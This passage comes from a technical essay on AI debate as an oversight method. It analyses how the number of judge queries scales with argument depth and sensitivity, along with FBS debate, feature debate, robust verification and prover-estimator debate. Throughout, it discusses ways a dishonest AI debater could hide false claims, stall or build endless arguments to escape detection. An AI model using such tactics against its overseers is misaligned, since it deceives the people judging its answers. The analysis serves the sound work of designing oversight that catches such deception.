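The number of debates grows as ρ^d, so the number of levels can matter even more than the limit on sensitivity. With a limit of 4, each extra level multiplies the number of debates by four. This seems to suggest that Alice should make her argument as compact as possible, but "compact" has no fixed technical meaning in work on debate. Barnes said that an argument needs to be compact as well as stable, but she didn't define compactness, and Li and colleagues state their theorems in terms of width, depth and sensitivity.

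An argument could be compact because it has few leaves, few levels, or few sub-claims under each claim. The number of leaves is the work a judge would face in checking everything. The depth is the number of rounds in one debate, and the width is the number of answers Alice writes in each round. For a fixed number of leaves, she can reduce the depth only by increasing the width. (Depth can also mean something else. For Lechner and colleagues, it counts the mistakes, past and future, that a debate can incur while the debaters learn how the judge decides.)

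If Bob can find the flaw himself, the size of the tree hardly affects the judge, as in the circuit debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The tree's shape matters when Bob has to draw from it at random.

### Four trees with 531,441 leaves

The number 531,441 equals 3^12, 9^6, 81^3 and 729^2, so full trees of four very different shapes have exactly this many leaves.

Suppose first that every aggregator is AND and Alice says that every claim is true. Then ρ equals q at each step, so ρ^d equals q^d. If one leaf is false, Bob needs 531,441 debates on average to catch her, whichever of the four trees she uses. For the same reason, rearranging or shortening an AND argument lowers the average only if it removes leaves. A proof with 1,000 steps takes 1,000 debates on average, whether Alice lists all the steps at once or presents ten lemmas with ten parts of ten steps each. If she finds a different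 proof with 400 steps, the average falls to 400.

Suppose that every aggregator is a majority vote and that Alice always claims two thirds of the votes. With three sub-claims, she claims two votes and needs both, so one misreported vote can overturn her conclusion and ρ is 2/1 = 2. With nine, she claims six and needs five, so overturning her conclusion takes two misreported votes and ρ is 6/2 = 3. With 81, it takes 14 of the 54 votes she claims, and with 729 it takes 122 of 486. For these widths q, ρ = 4q/(q + 3), which approaches 4, the value Li and colleagues give for a two-thirds majority.

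The last column of this table is ρ^d, the average number of debates Bob needs if Alice misreports as little as possible. All the figures are calculations that assume the judge makes no mistakes.

| Width and depth | ρ at each step | Leaves Alice relies on | Fewest false leaves that overturn her conclusion | Average number of debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 3, d = 12 | 2 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |
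| q = 9, d = 6 | 3 | 46,656 | 64 | 729 |
| q = 81, d = 3 | about 3.86 | 157,464 | 2,744 | about 57 |
| q = 729, d = 2 | about 3.98 | 236,196 | 14,884 | about 16 |

Each step is more sensitive in the wider trees, but ρ stays below 4, and the number of levels falls from twelve to two. A single vote over all 531,441 leaves would reduce the average to about four debates.

Alice writes the least in the tree with 81 sub-claims per claim, although the widest tree takes the judge the least time. She writes 36 answers per debate in the narrowest tree and 1,458 in the widest. Over the average number of debates, she writes about 147,000 answers in the first tree, 39,000 in the second, 14,000 in the third and 23,000 in the fourth.

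The four trees express different arguments, so she can't choose between them on shape alone. One false leaf can overturn the conclusion in the narrowest tree, while the widest requires at least 14,884. Even the same nine facts can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how they are grouped. Suppose four of them are true, two in one group of three and two in another. Two of the three groups then have a majority of true facts, so a majority vote over the groups passes, but a single majority vote over all nine facts fails.

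Merging two levels while keeping the original rule doesn't help either. If Alice claims two of three facts in each of two groups, her conclusion depends on four facts, and an error in any of them overturns it. The argument has a ρ of 4 when presented as one step with nine sub-claims, and a ρ of 2 at each step when presented as two, which also multiplies to 4. To reduce the number of debates, Alice needs an argument in which many pieces of evidence bear directly on the conclusion.

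Where she can't find one, the depth limits how sensitive each step may be. If the judge can hold an average of 1,000 debates, ρ can be as high as 31.6 with two levels and 10 with three, but only about 1.78 with twelve. Even a unanimous vote of nine at every step, which has a ρ of 1.8, would slightly exceed that average with twelve levels.

Li and colleagues assume that the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length, n. The number of debates then grows as a power of n, and the reduction in work compared with checking every leaf is also a power of n. The number of debates can still be large, averaging about a million for ten levels with a ρ of 4.

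### Steps of unequal sensitivity

In most arguments, some steps are more sensitive than others. The proof for FBS debate treats each level separately, so the chances of staying on a false answer multiply, and ρ^d becomes ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_d. The earlier claim for damages, with three points and five pieces of evidence for each, had sensitivities of 3 and 5/3. Their product is 5, so Bob needs five debates on average to expose a false claim, although the tree has 15 leaves. The order of the levels does not affect the product.

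One sensitive step therefore doesn't ruin a whole argument. This matters because the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. Suppose Alice uses two-thirds majorities over 99 studies at two levels, with an AND of 20 parts between them. The product is about 15 × 20, or 300 debates.

But FBS debate uses one limit for every step. To allow the AND, the trainer would have to set that limit to 20, which would let a dishonest Alice make all three steps that sensitive. The guaranteed detection rate would then fall to one in 8,000. A separate limit for each level would avoid this, and the same proof would cover that version.

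Redundant evidence adds leaves but can lower ρ. Suppose the debaters accept a finding if at least three laboratories have replicated it. If Alice cites exactly three, each is essential and ρ is 3. Citing a fourth lowers ρ to 4/2 = 2, and citing six lowers it to 6/4 = 1.5. If the same rule applies at each of four levels, citing three replications each time gives a tree with 81 leaves that takes 81 debates on average to check. Citing six gives 1,296 leaves, 16 times as many, but takes only about five debates, a sixteenth as many.

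Extra evidence adds debates when one piece would have been enough. If each of the three points in the claim for damages needed only one document to settle it, the tree would have three leaves and take three debates. With five pieces of evidence per point, it would take five debates. The larger tree is still better if no single document can show whether there was a breach.

### How small a leaf has to be

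Alice could also make a tree shallower by stopping before she reaches claims that the judge can settle with one question. This reduces the number of debates, but the judge may be unable to decide the claims at the bottom.

The tree with three levels and 81 sub-claims under each claim takes about 57 debates on average. Removing its bottom level reduces it to 6,561 leaves and lowers the average to about 15 debates. But each new leaf is a claim that previously rested on 81 smaller ones. If the judge has to examine all 81 to answer it, 15 debates require about 1,200 small checks instead of 57. Guessing would avoid these checks, but the guarantee would no longer hold because the proof assumes that answers at the leaves are correct.

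### Arguments that never reach a leaf

Some arguments go on forever and have no leaves. The discussion under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post about using debate to expose bad arguments, gives a simple example. Alice claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and 3 is one more than 2, so 2 + 2 must be one less than 6. If Bob challenges 2 + 3 = 6, she can derive it in the same way from 2 + 4 = 7, and that from 2 + 5 = 8. Her answers are always consistent with each other, and the chain of false answers beneath the root never ends at a leaf where the judge could contradict her.

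Under a standard called D-acceptability, an answer is acceptable if no other answer is judged better after D steps of debate. The post raises the worry that an answer might pass for every value of D and still depend on an endless argument. A commenter replied that this is a danger only when no answer has an argument that reaches its leaves within D steps, because an answer with such an argument beats any answer whose only arguments are longer.

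FBS debate has such a limit because the parties fix d before they start. With three levels, Alice has to submit 2 + 5 = 8 to the judge, and she loses. If her final claim were too hard for the judge, the debate would need a rule for who wins. Making Alice lose would follow the commenter's proposal, which leaves her responsible for finishing in time.

An honest Alice also loses under this rule if her shortest argument is too deep. The commenter accepted that debaters have no incentive to be honest when they know something but can't explain it to a person within the limit. A later comment says the assumption that every question has a checkable tree of limited depth is presumably false. With a higher limit, Alice can defend more true answers, but each additional level multiplies the number of debates by up to ρ.

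Cross-examination is another solution. If Alice commits to her whole argument, Bob can point to a branch that doesn't end. The commenter noted that this works for very large trees only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

A short honest argument also helps only if the debate follows it. Suppose Bob has a finite argument that 2 + 2 = 4. Alice would rather spend the debate on her own endless argument, and she can say that Bob's probably has a mistake somewhere that would take too long to find. One remedy suggested in the discussion was to explore both arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

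The original post proposed a scoring rule to discourage endless replies. A debater would gain one point for a convincing rebuttal and lose two for being rebutted, so someone with only dishonest replies left would do best to concede. But an honest debater might also concede, for fear that a dishonest reply would convince the judge. By the end of the discussion, the author thought the rule would be useful only in rather strange circumstances.

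Limiting the number of levels doesn't limit the time a debate takes. Another commenter imagined debaters who speak for 10 minutes, then 20, then 40, then 80, each explaining why the previous speech was wrong. At that rate, the tenth speech would last 85 hours. The rules therefore need to limit the length of each step as well as the number of steps.

Some true answers have no supporting argument of any length. The author's example was what Plato ate two days before he met Socrates. The answer might be fish, but if no evidence survives, Alice can't build a tree for it. The reply was that the honest answer is then either "nobody can know" or a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate.

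### When more rounds do not help

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied how the judge's error depends on the number of rounds. In their model, called feature debate, the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on many basic facts, or features. Alice and Bob know all the features, and each gives an answer. In every round, each reveals one feature to the judge. Neither lies about a feature, because the other could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with correct probabilities for all possible worlds and updates them correctly. After N rounds, the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

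If the answer depends on at most N features, a debate of N rounds produces the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. Kovařík and Carey prove that when the answer depends on N + 1 features, so the debate is one round too short, the error can be 1, the largest possible, in the worst case and 1/2 on average.

One of their difficult questions is whether all of K features are true, when each has an even chance of being true. If they are all true, the debater defending "yes" has to reveal every one, while the other debater only has to avoid helping. With ten features, the judge gives "yes" a probability of about 3% after seeing five, 25% after eight and 50% after nine.

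More rounds can also make no difference until the last one. Suppose the question is whether the number of true features is odd. Any feature the judge hasn't seen could change the answer, so the judge's estimate stays at exactly 1/2. If there are 100 features and one debater avoids revealing relevant ones, a 99-round debate leaves the judge as uncertain as at the start, while a 100-round debate settles the question.

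If true features are rare, the judge is confident but keeps changing sides. Suppose there are ten features, each with a 1% chance of being true, and all ten are true. The judge begins more than 90% sure that the number of true features is even. After seeing one feature, the judge is more than 90% sure that it is odd, and after another, that it is even again, so whoever speaks last has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order as a test: if this changes the debaters' rewards significantly, the debate is probably far from finding the truth.

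A dishonest debater can also use up the rounds by stalling. In one example, Bob reveals an unlikely problem with Alice's correct answer, and the judge's estimate drops to zero. Alice then has to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves the problem. If each problem takes four such facts to solve, Alice needs twenty rounds to answer the problems Bob can raise in five.

The error falls sooner when the features are independent pieces of evidence about one unknown fact. Their effects on the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) then add up, and each debater does best to use the strongest evidence. If they present it in order of strength, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose the log-odds favour Alice by 3, Bob's last argument moved them by 0.2, and ten rounds remain. Bob's remaining arguments can each move them by at most 0.2, or 2 in total, which isn't enough to win if the judge only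 has to choose between yes and no.

Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments that reveal only one binary digit of a feature. If each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L measures how strongly the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, the error is at most about 3% after 25 rounds and 0.1% after 100. The square root appears because revealing the first k digits of the k most important features takes k² arguments.

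Each round of feature debate shows the judge two more features, one from each debater, while a round in a decomposition tree moves the debate down one level. Kovařík and Carey say that real debates could save time by letting debaters make high-level claims and holding them to those claims. In the question about 100 features, Alice could state all 100 values at once. If her answer is wrong, at least one of those values is wrong, and Bob can point to it for the judge to check. But if Bob doesn't know the values, he again has to pick one at random. Any single error reverses the answer, so ρ is 100, and he may need 100 debates on average to catch her.

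## Why no cleverer search needs fewer judgments

Alice can lower the number of debates much more by finding a better argument than by searching the same argument more cleverly. Li and colleagues prove that if the judge is a black box, the number of questions needed to tell a true conclusion from a false one grows as ρ^d, whatever method the checker uses.

A checker that always answers "true" is right about every true conclusion without asking the judge anything, so the theorem compares two possible worlds. In the true world, the judge's answers at the leaves make Alice's conclusion true. In the false world, some of those answers differ, making her conclusion false. The tree looks the same in both worlds, so the checker can tell them apart only by asking the judge. The checker's advantage is the difference between its chances of accepting her conclusion in the two worlds.

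Suppose every step of the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ in the true world. For any checker that asks at most m questions, there is then a false world in which

advantage ≤ m × ρ^(−d).

Now suppose the checker is wrong with probability at most ε in either world. It accepts the conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε in the true world and at most ε in the false one, so its advantage is at least 1 − 2ε. It therefore needs

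m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.8 × 1,024, or about 819.

### Hiding the error where the checker rarely looks

The proof constructs the false world based on how the checker distributes its questions. In one step, for example, Alice claims 66 of 99 studies, and reversing any 17 of them overturns the majority. If the 66 studies are arranged in a circle, a random run of 17 neighbours includes each study with probability 17/66. On average, such a run therefore receives at most 17/66 of the checker's questions, however the checker distributes them, so at least one run must receive no more than that.

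The same reasoning works for any aggregator. Suppose its fractional block sensitivity is R, and we pick a sensitive block with probability proportional to its weight w_B. Each sub-claim is then in the chosen block with probability at most 1/R, so some sensitive block receives at most 1/R of the questions.

To apply this to a whole tree, let R be the sensitivity of the root to the answers at the leaves. In the true world, the probabilities that the checker asks about each leaf add up to at most m. Some sensitive block H therefore has a total of at most m/R, so the checker asks about at least one leaf in H with probability at most m/R. The false world is the true world with the judge's answers reversed only on H, which changes the root because H is a sensitive block.

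Until the checker asks about a leaf in H, it gets the same answers in both worlds. Alice can also say in the false world whatever she would have said in the true one. The checker's verdict can therefore differ between the worlds only if the checker asks about a leaf in H, which limits its advantage to m/R.

Basing each question on earlier answers doesn't help the checker, because those answers are the same in both worlds until it reaches H. Seeing the whole tree doesn't help either, because the two worlds have the same claims and aggregators and differ only in the judge's answers. An honest Bob can suggest where to look, but he also has to learn about the leaves by asking, and Li and colleagues count his questions in m. They gave the checker all these aids so that the bound would also hold for an ordinary debate without them.

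### Why the sensitivities multiply

The remaining step is to show that R is at least ρ^d. However the checker spreads its questions over the leaves, each branch below the root receives some share of them. By the single-step argument, there is a set of branches that together receive at most 1/ρ of the questions and whose reversal would change the root. Within each of these branches, the same argument gives a set of claims one level down that together receive at most 1/ρ of that branch's share. Repeating this for d levels gives a set of leaves that together receive at most ρ^(−d) of all the questions and whose reversal changes the root.

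When steps differ in sensitivity, the same proof limits a checker's advantage to the number of questions it asks divided by the product of the sensitivities. In the earlier two-level example about a statistical assumption, the sensitivities are 66/17 and 2.5, and their product is about 9.7. A checker that asks three questions therefore has an advantage of at most 3/9.7, or about 31%.

This multiplication can fail if each rule is rated only by its worst case. Gilmer and colleagues show that the sensitivity of a combined rule is then at most the product, and equals it only under certain conditions. Suppose a legal claim requires three points, and any one of five documents can establish each point. The worst-case sensitivities are 3 for the AND and 5 for each OR, but the combined rule never exceeds 5. The two maximums can't occur together, because an OR reaches 5 only when none of its documents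 supports its point, and the AND reaches 3 only when all three points hold. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each step at the answers it has in the true world.

They also acknowledge that the ρ^d scale follows from this earlier theory. Their own theorem states it in terms of debate and gives an explicit limit on the advantage when the checker can see the tree. For ordinary randomised algorithms, which have no claimed answers to verify, the idea that query counts multiply in this way was still a conjecture in 2020, when *The Power of Many Samples in Query Complexity* proved a partial version using fractional block sensitivity.

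### How much room is left

FBS debate already reaches the limit with one question. In the two-level example, Bob's weighted draw exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/9.7, and no other way of choosing a single question can guarantee a higher probability.

Repeating the debate is less efficient, because Bob may return to leaves that the judge has already checked. The table compares the bound with the number of FBS debates for ρ = 4 and d = 5, calculated from the two theorems. The bound assumes that an honest Alice never loses, which is why it is higher than 819 for 90%.

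| Chance of catching Alice | Fewest questions the bound allows | FBS debates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | 710 |
| 90% | 922 | 2,357 |
| 99% | 1,014 | 4,714 |

For an AND tree with 1,024 leaves, a checker can match the middle column by choosing that many different leaves at random. A cleverer search can therefore reduce the number of judgments by a factor of about 4.6 at 99%. But adding one more level to the tree multiplies the bound by four, and a cleverer search can't prevent that.

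Li and colleagues call their protocol instance optimal because the bound applies to each particular tree, not just to the hardest tree of a given size. It shows that the tree with three levels of 66-of-99 majorities requires about 58 judgments for near-certainty, while an AND tree of the same size requires judging nearly all 970,299 leaves. A conventional worst-case bound might show only that some tree of that size requires about 970,299 judgments. FBS debate matches the per-tree bound up to a constant factor for a fixed chance of detection, with an extra logarithmic factor when the judge wants the chance of a miss to shrink as questions get longer.

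A question counts towards the bound whether a person or a model of the judge answers it. With an accurate model that takes little compute, Bob can do most of the searching on people's behalf, as he does on the judge's behalf in the circuit debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But he and the judge together must still ask at least as many questions as the bound requires.

### Repeated questions and other arguments

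The multiplication step assumes that every leaf contains a different question. Li and colleagues give the example of an AND whose q leaves all contain the same question. Its sensitivity is q, but answering that one question determines its value. If all the leaves in a tree with ten levels of width 4 contained the same question, the formula would give 4^10, or more than a million questions, when one is enough.

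Without this assumption, the limit of m/R still holds if R measures sensitivity to the distinct questions. Only the claim that R is at least ρ^d fails, because reversing an answer in one branch can also change other branches.

Another method can also beat FBS debate when claims are repeated. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 claims, of which 99 are that the same data set is genuine and one is that the code is correct. Two judgments are enough to check them all, but Bob's linear program treats the claims as separate, so if the code is wrong, he finds the error in only one debate out of 100. The parties could merge the duplicates before Bob draws a claim, but this is harder when the duplicates are in branches that Alice hasn't written yet.

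The theorem also assumes a fixed tree, so it doesn't rule out checking a different argument with fewer questions. Li and colleagues say that if even the best tree for a claim has sensitivity ρ at every step, checking that claim takes on the order of ρ^d questions. This is true only if there is no evidence about the claim besides the judge's answers at the leaves.

The bound treats the leaves of the tree as a black box, so it ignores anything else known about them. When Alice passes off a composite number as prime, the bound is about 10^308 questions, one for each leaf, but the Miller–Rabin test exposes her answer almost at once. The proof of the bound needs one world in which the number has a factor and another in which it has none, and only one of these is mathematically possible. If each leaf is instead a question about a person's opinion of one of 1,000 passages in a contract, it is much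 harder to rule out a world in which that person objects to just one.

### One AI and a computation that tolerates errors

Chen and colleagues keep the black box but do without Bob. Their first condition is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that on every input, changing at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers doesn't change the result. When later questions depend on earlier answers, changing one answer can alter many of the questions that follow. The answers to those altered questions don't count towards ε as long as they are correct for the questions actually asked.

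For a computation of this kind, a verifier can question Alice as follows:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and records every question to the judge with its answer. She sends the verifier a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that commits her to its contents.
2. She proves that she knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to her result. A cryptographic method published by Kilian in 1992 makes this proof short and quick to check, without any questions to the judge.
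3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the verifier compares her answers with the judge's.

If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong, the verifier misses all the wrong ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. If at most a fraction ε are wrong, robustness guarantees the right result. With ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 judgments, whether the record has ten thousand entries or a million.

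These figures apply when Alice has limited computing power and can't break the hash. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure even if her computing power is unlimited. That version takes more judgments when the questions come in successive levels, and the verifier has to process more data as the record grows.

Robustness implies low sensitivity. In an ε-robust computation with ℓ answers, every sensitive block contains more than εℓ answers. Giving each answer a weight of 1/(εℓ) therefore satisfies the constraints of Bob's linear program. The total weight is 1/ε, so the FBS is at most 1/ε.

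But low sensitivity doesn't imply robustness. Suppose a finding requires genuine data and at least 50 of 99 replications, and all 100 claims are true. Its FBS is 1 + 99/50, or 2.98, because Bob can give the data a weight of 1. One false answer about the data would still overturn the finding, so the computation tolerates no errors, and uniform sampling would check the data only once in 100 draws on average.

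In the tree with three levels of 66-of-99 majorities, overturning the conclusion takes at least 17³ = 4,913 false leaves, about 0.5% of the total. If every input had at least that margin, the method of Chen and colleagues would need about 395 judgments for an 86% chance of detection, while FBS debate needs about 117. Their method would also require Alice to work out all 970,299 leaf answers, compared with about 35,000 over the 117 debates, but the verifier would not need a second debater.

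Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or by taking the majority answer from several people. This can correct for a judge's occasional mistakes, but it doesn't make an AND robust. Suppose a conclusion depends on all of 1,000 steps, and Alice reports three answers for each. She can overturn the conclusion by misreporting two of the 3,000 answers, or one in 1,500, whereas with one answer per step she had to misreport one in 1,000. Random checks are therefore less likely to find her lie. Redundancy would have to come from separate lines of argument for the conclusion. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

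### A judge whose answers follow a polynomial

Their other result assumes nothing about the computation but makes a very strong assumption about the judge. It builds on a classical theorem, IP = PSPACE, by which a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. The proof rewrites the computation as polynomials over a finite field (a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication) and checks them at random points. This requires access to the inside of the computation, because a black box that answers only yes-or-no questions has no values at points that don't correspond to such questions.

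Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the judge's answers have low degree, meaning that for each question length, a polynomial P over a finite field gives the judge's answer to every question of that length, with the question encoded as a number in the field. The degree of P may grow only polynomially with the length of the question. The verifier may also ask for the value of P at any number in the field, including numbers that encode no question.

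Alice commits to two polynomials. G encodes all her questions, with the i-th at G(i), and F encodes the answers, so F(z) should equal P(G(z)) for every z. She proves that these questions and answers lead to her result. The verifier then picks a random number u, gets F(u) and G(u) from Alice, and asks the judge for the single value P(G(u)).

One question is enough because two different polynomials of degree k agree on at most k numbers, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. A single false answer therefore makes F differ from P(G) almost everywhere. If Alice reports a million answers and P has degree 100, F and P(G) can agree on at most about 100 million numbers. In a field with 2^128 elements, the verifier's chance of picking one of them is less than 1 in 10^30.

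This works even for an AND of a million answers, which has an FBS of a million. The lower bound doesn't apply because it relies on a false world that reverses the judge's answers on one block and leaves the others unchanged, and a low-degree polynomial can't change in only a few places. Li and colleagues therefore describe the low-degree result as orthogonal to their bound.

### Whether anyone can open up human judgment

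Chen and colleagues point out that any database of yes-or-no entries can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone has to do a large computation before the verifier can obtain that value with little work.

Human judgment poses a more basic difficulty, because a person can't understand a random number in the field as a question, let alone answer it consistently with a polynomial. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could be adapted, because someone would need to "read the code" that implements the judgment. They leave open whether a weaker relaxation of the black box might help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, given that he can solve the same problems she can. Chen and colleagues see their low-degree result as a step towards judges that a simple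 machine learning model could learn to imitate.

A model trained to predict the judge does have code to read, so Alice could use cryptographic proofs to show what it would answer at every leaf without questioning a person. But the proofs would show only that her answers match the model's. If the model and the person disagreed on one sensitive block, she could defend a false conclusion without misreporting any of the model's answers. Finding that disagreement would require questioning the person, and without further knowledge of where the model goes wrong, the ρ^d bound applies to those questions too.

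## Scoring Bob's probabilities instead of his choice of target

Finding out whether a particular conclusion is false can take on the order of ρ^d questions to the judge, but a trainer can remove the incentive to lie without finding the lie. This is the idea behind prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in July 2026 to correct the definition of stability. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true instead of choosing one to attack, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. She can't do that reliably if neither debater can locate the flaw in her argument.

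### The rules

The debate has d levels, and ρ is again a limit on sensitivity. The limit only sets the size of the rewards. Nobody checks it during the debate, whereas Bob does in FBS debate.

Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A trusted random generator draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice receives ρ^(−(d+1)) if the draw matches her answer. Each level k, counting down from d to 1, then has five moves:

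1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The generator draws one combination, and the aggregator turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives ρ^(−k) × (verdict − Bob's earlier probability). If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the opposite sign, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
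5. She picks a sub-claim to debate next. Bob's probability for it follows from the probabilities he gave to the combinations.

At the leaf, Alice says one last time which way Bob is wrong. The judge's answer replaces the verdict, and the reward has its full weight of 1. If the judge needs evidence from Alice, a fresh copy of her that hasn't seen the debate supplies it, so the copy can't adapt the evidence to what Bob has said. Bob receives the negative of Alice's total.

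The rewards at the intermediate levels test whether Bob is consistent. If he called a claim unlikely but then assigns its parts probabilities that imply it is likely, Alice can collect the difference, provided she predicted its direction.

### One wrong entry among ten

Suppose Alice claims that all ten entries in an expense account are correct. Both debaters know from the bank statement that exactly one entry is wrong, but neither knows which. The judge can check only one receipt. The tree has one level and ρ is 4, so the initial reward is 1/16, the inconsistency reward has a weight of 1/4, and the leaf reward has a weight of 1.

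Bob gives Alice's claim a probability of 0%. The generator therefore draws "no", and Alice, who answered "yes", receives nothing. She says that 0% is too low and lists the ten entries. Bob replies that exactly one of them is wrong, and that each has a 1/10 chance of being the wrong one. Every combination he considers possible contains a wrong entry, so the verdict is 0, which matches his earlier probability. Alice again receives nothing.

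She now has to pick an entry, which Bob considers 90% likely to be correct. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 when the entry is correct and loses 0.9 when it is wrong. Her average gain is

(9/10 × 0.1) − (1/10 × 0.9) = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. With q entries, Bob gives each a probability of 1/q of being wrong, so he is off by only 1/q when Alice picks a correct one. If q is 10 and she splits each entry into ten parts, hiding the error among those too, he gives each part a probability of 1/100.

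Alice would have won nine out of ten debates under the blind search. When Bob's probabilities are scored instead, she gains nothing on average, even though nobody has found the wrong entry.

The example also shows why Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of entries. If he treated the entries as independent, each with a 90% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. That contradicts his earlier probability of 0%. Alice would then receive 0.35/4, or about 0.09, on average, which is more than the 1/16, or about 0.06, that an honest Alice with a stable argument can count on.

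### Why the rewards grow by a factor of ρ

Even if Alice is honest, Bob may give wrong probabilities on purpose. Suppose her claim is true, Bob gives it a probability of 60%, and ρ is 4. He can rate each sub-claim only 10 percentage points too low and still be consistent, because these errors can add up to his 40-point error on the whole claim. Alice has no inconsistency to point to, and by the time the judge answers, Bob's error has shrunk to a quarter of its original size. The rewards therefore have to grow as fast as the errors can shrink.

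Let e_k be Bob's error about the current claim at level k. Alice always says truthfully which way he is wrong and picks the sub-claim about which he is most wrong. By the definition of ρ-stability, Bob's combinations give the wrong verdict with probability at most ρ × e_(k−1). Her expected reward at level k is therefore at least

ρ^(−k) × (e_k − ρ × e_(k−1)) = ρ^(−k) × e_k − ρ^(−(k−1)) × e_(k−1).

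The term subtracted at each level is the term added at the next, so all the intermediate terms cancel. Adding the reward of e_0 at the leaf leaves ρ^(−d) × e_d, where e_d is Bob's error about the original answer. That error also lowers her chance of receiving the initial reward, so her expected total is at least

ρ^(−(d+1)) × (1 − e_d) + ρ^(−d) × e_d.

Since ρ is at least 1, this is never less than ρ^(−(d+1)), and Bob does best by being accurate.

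If the rewards grew more slowly, Bob could gain from the shrinking error. With equal weights, Alice would lose 0.4 of the initial reward to his 40-point error and recover only 0.1 at the leaf. If the rewards grew faster than ρ, honesty would still be the better strategy, but the initial reward would be smaller relative to the rest.

Stability matters because an unstable argument lets Bob shrink his error too quickly. Suppose the expense account has 100 entries, all correct. Bob can give the whole account a 0% probability of being correct and spread the doubt across the entries, giving each a 99% probability. Alice then gains only 0.01 at the leaf, compared with the 0.06 she could gain with a stable argument. Protecting Bob against obfuscation has this drawback because he would give exactly the same probabilities if one entry really were wrong and nobody could find it.

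### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

Hidden errors often follow a pattern. Suppose five of the ten entries are in a foreign currency, and the wrong entry is one of those five in 80% of accounts. Each domestic entry is then correct 96% of the time. If Bob still says 90%, Alice can pick a domestic entry, say "too low" and gain 0.06 on average, about as much as she would by being honest. To prevent this, Bob must say 96% for domestic entries and 84% for foreign ones.

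He doesn't need to remove every pattern, only those that Alice can exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob with limited computing power can always do this. Their proof builds his estimates as follows:

1. Give every combination of sub-claim answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test, computable with Alice's abilities, whose average score under these probabilities differs from its average under the true answers by at least δ.
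3. If there is one, adjust the probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference, and search again. If there is none, stop.

This is online gradient descent, a standard method that makes a small correction after each mistake. Its general guarantee limits the number of corrections to a constant times 2^q/δ². When it stops, Alice can distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth by at most δ on average, even if neither Alice nor Bob is close to knowing which sub-claim is false.

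Her rewards are tests of this kind. If she could earn more than 2δ on average at some level, her choices there would reveal a difference between Bob's estimates and the truth. Across all levels, she can therefore gain only a small multiple of dδ beyond the initial reward, which she receives about as often as her original answer is correct.

The construction can't be run, because each correction needs the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. It proves only that a suitable Bob exists. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post, Pfau asked Barnes whether she thought an existence proof was too weak to matter in practice. A trainer would have to find such a Bob by ordinary training and couldn't directly confirm that he was good enough.

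The proof also assumes that Bob has the same abilities as Alice. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may have arguments that Bob can't defend himself against.

### The two halves of the theorem

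**Completeness.** Suppose that Alice can answer every claim in her tree correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and that every step of the tree is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then she has a strategy that earns an expected reward of at least ρ^(−(d+1)) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions. This holds against every Bob, even one with unlimited computing power.

**Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's and every allowance η > 0, some Bob of limited size holds her expected reward, averaged over the questions, to at most

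P(her answer is correct) × ρ^(−(d+1)) + η.

Soundness doesn't require stability. Alice may use an unstable argument or questions that nobody can answer, and the limit still applies.

If she always answers truthfully and has stable arguments, she earns at least ρ^(−(d+1)). If she lies about half the questions, she earns at most half that amount plus η. The allowance η must therefore be small compared with ρ^(−(d+1)), or she could earn as much by lying as by being honest.

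### How large a signal training receives

When a trainer rewards winning, the difference in reward between honest and dishonest answers limits how fast a debater can learn honesty. Under the blind search, this difference is only q^(−d), and a dishonest debater's first loss takes q^d debates on average. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a difference of order ρ^(−d), so a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates to appear.

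For example, if a tree has three levels, nine sub-claims under each claim and two-thirds majorities, ρ is 3 at every step, so the count falls from 729 to about 27. This estimate omits one factor of ρ, since the theorem's exact reward for honesty is 1/81.

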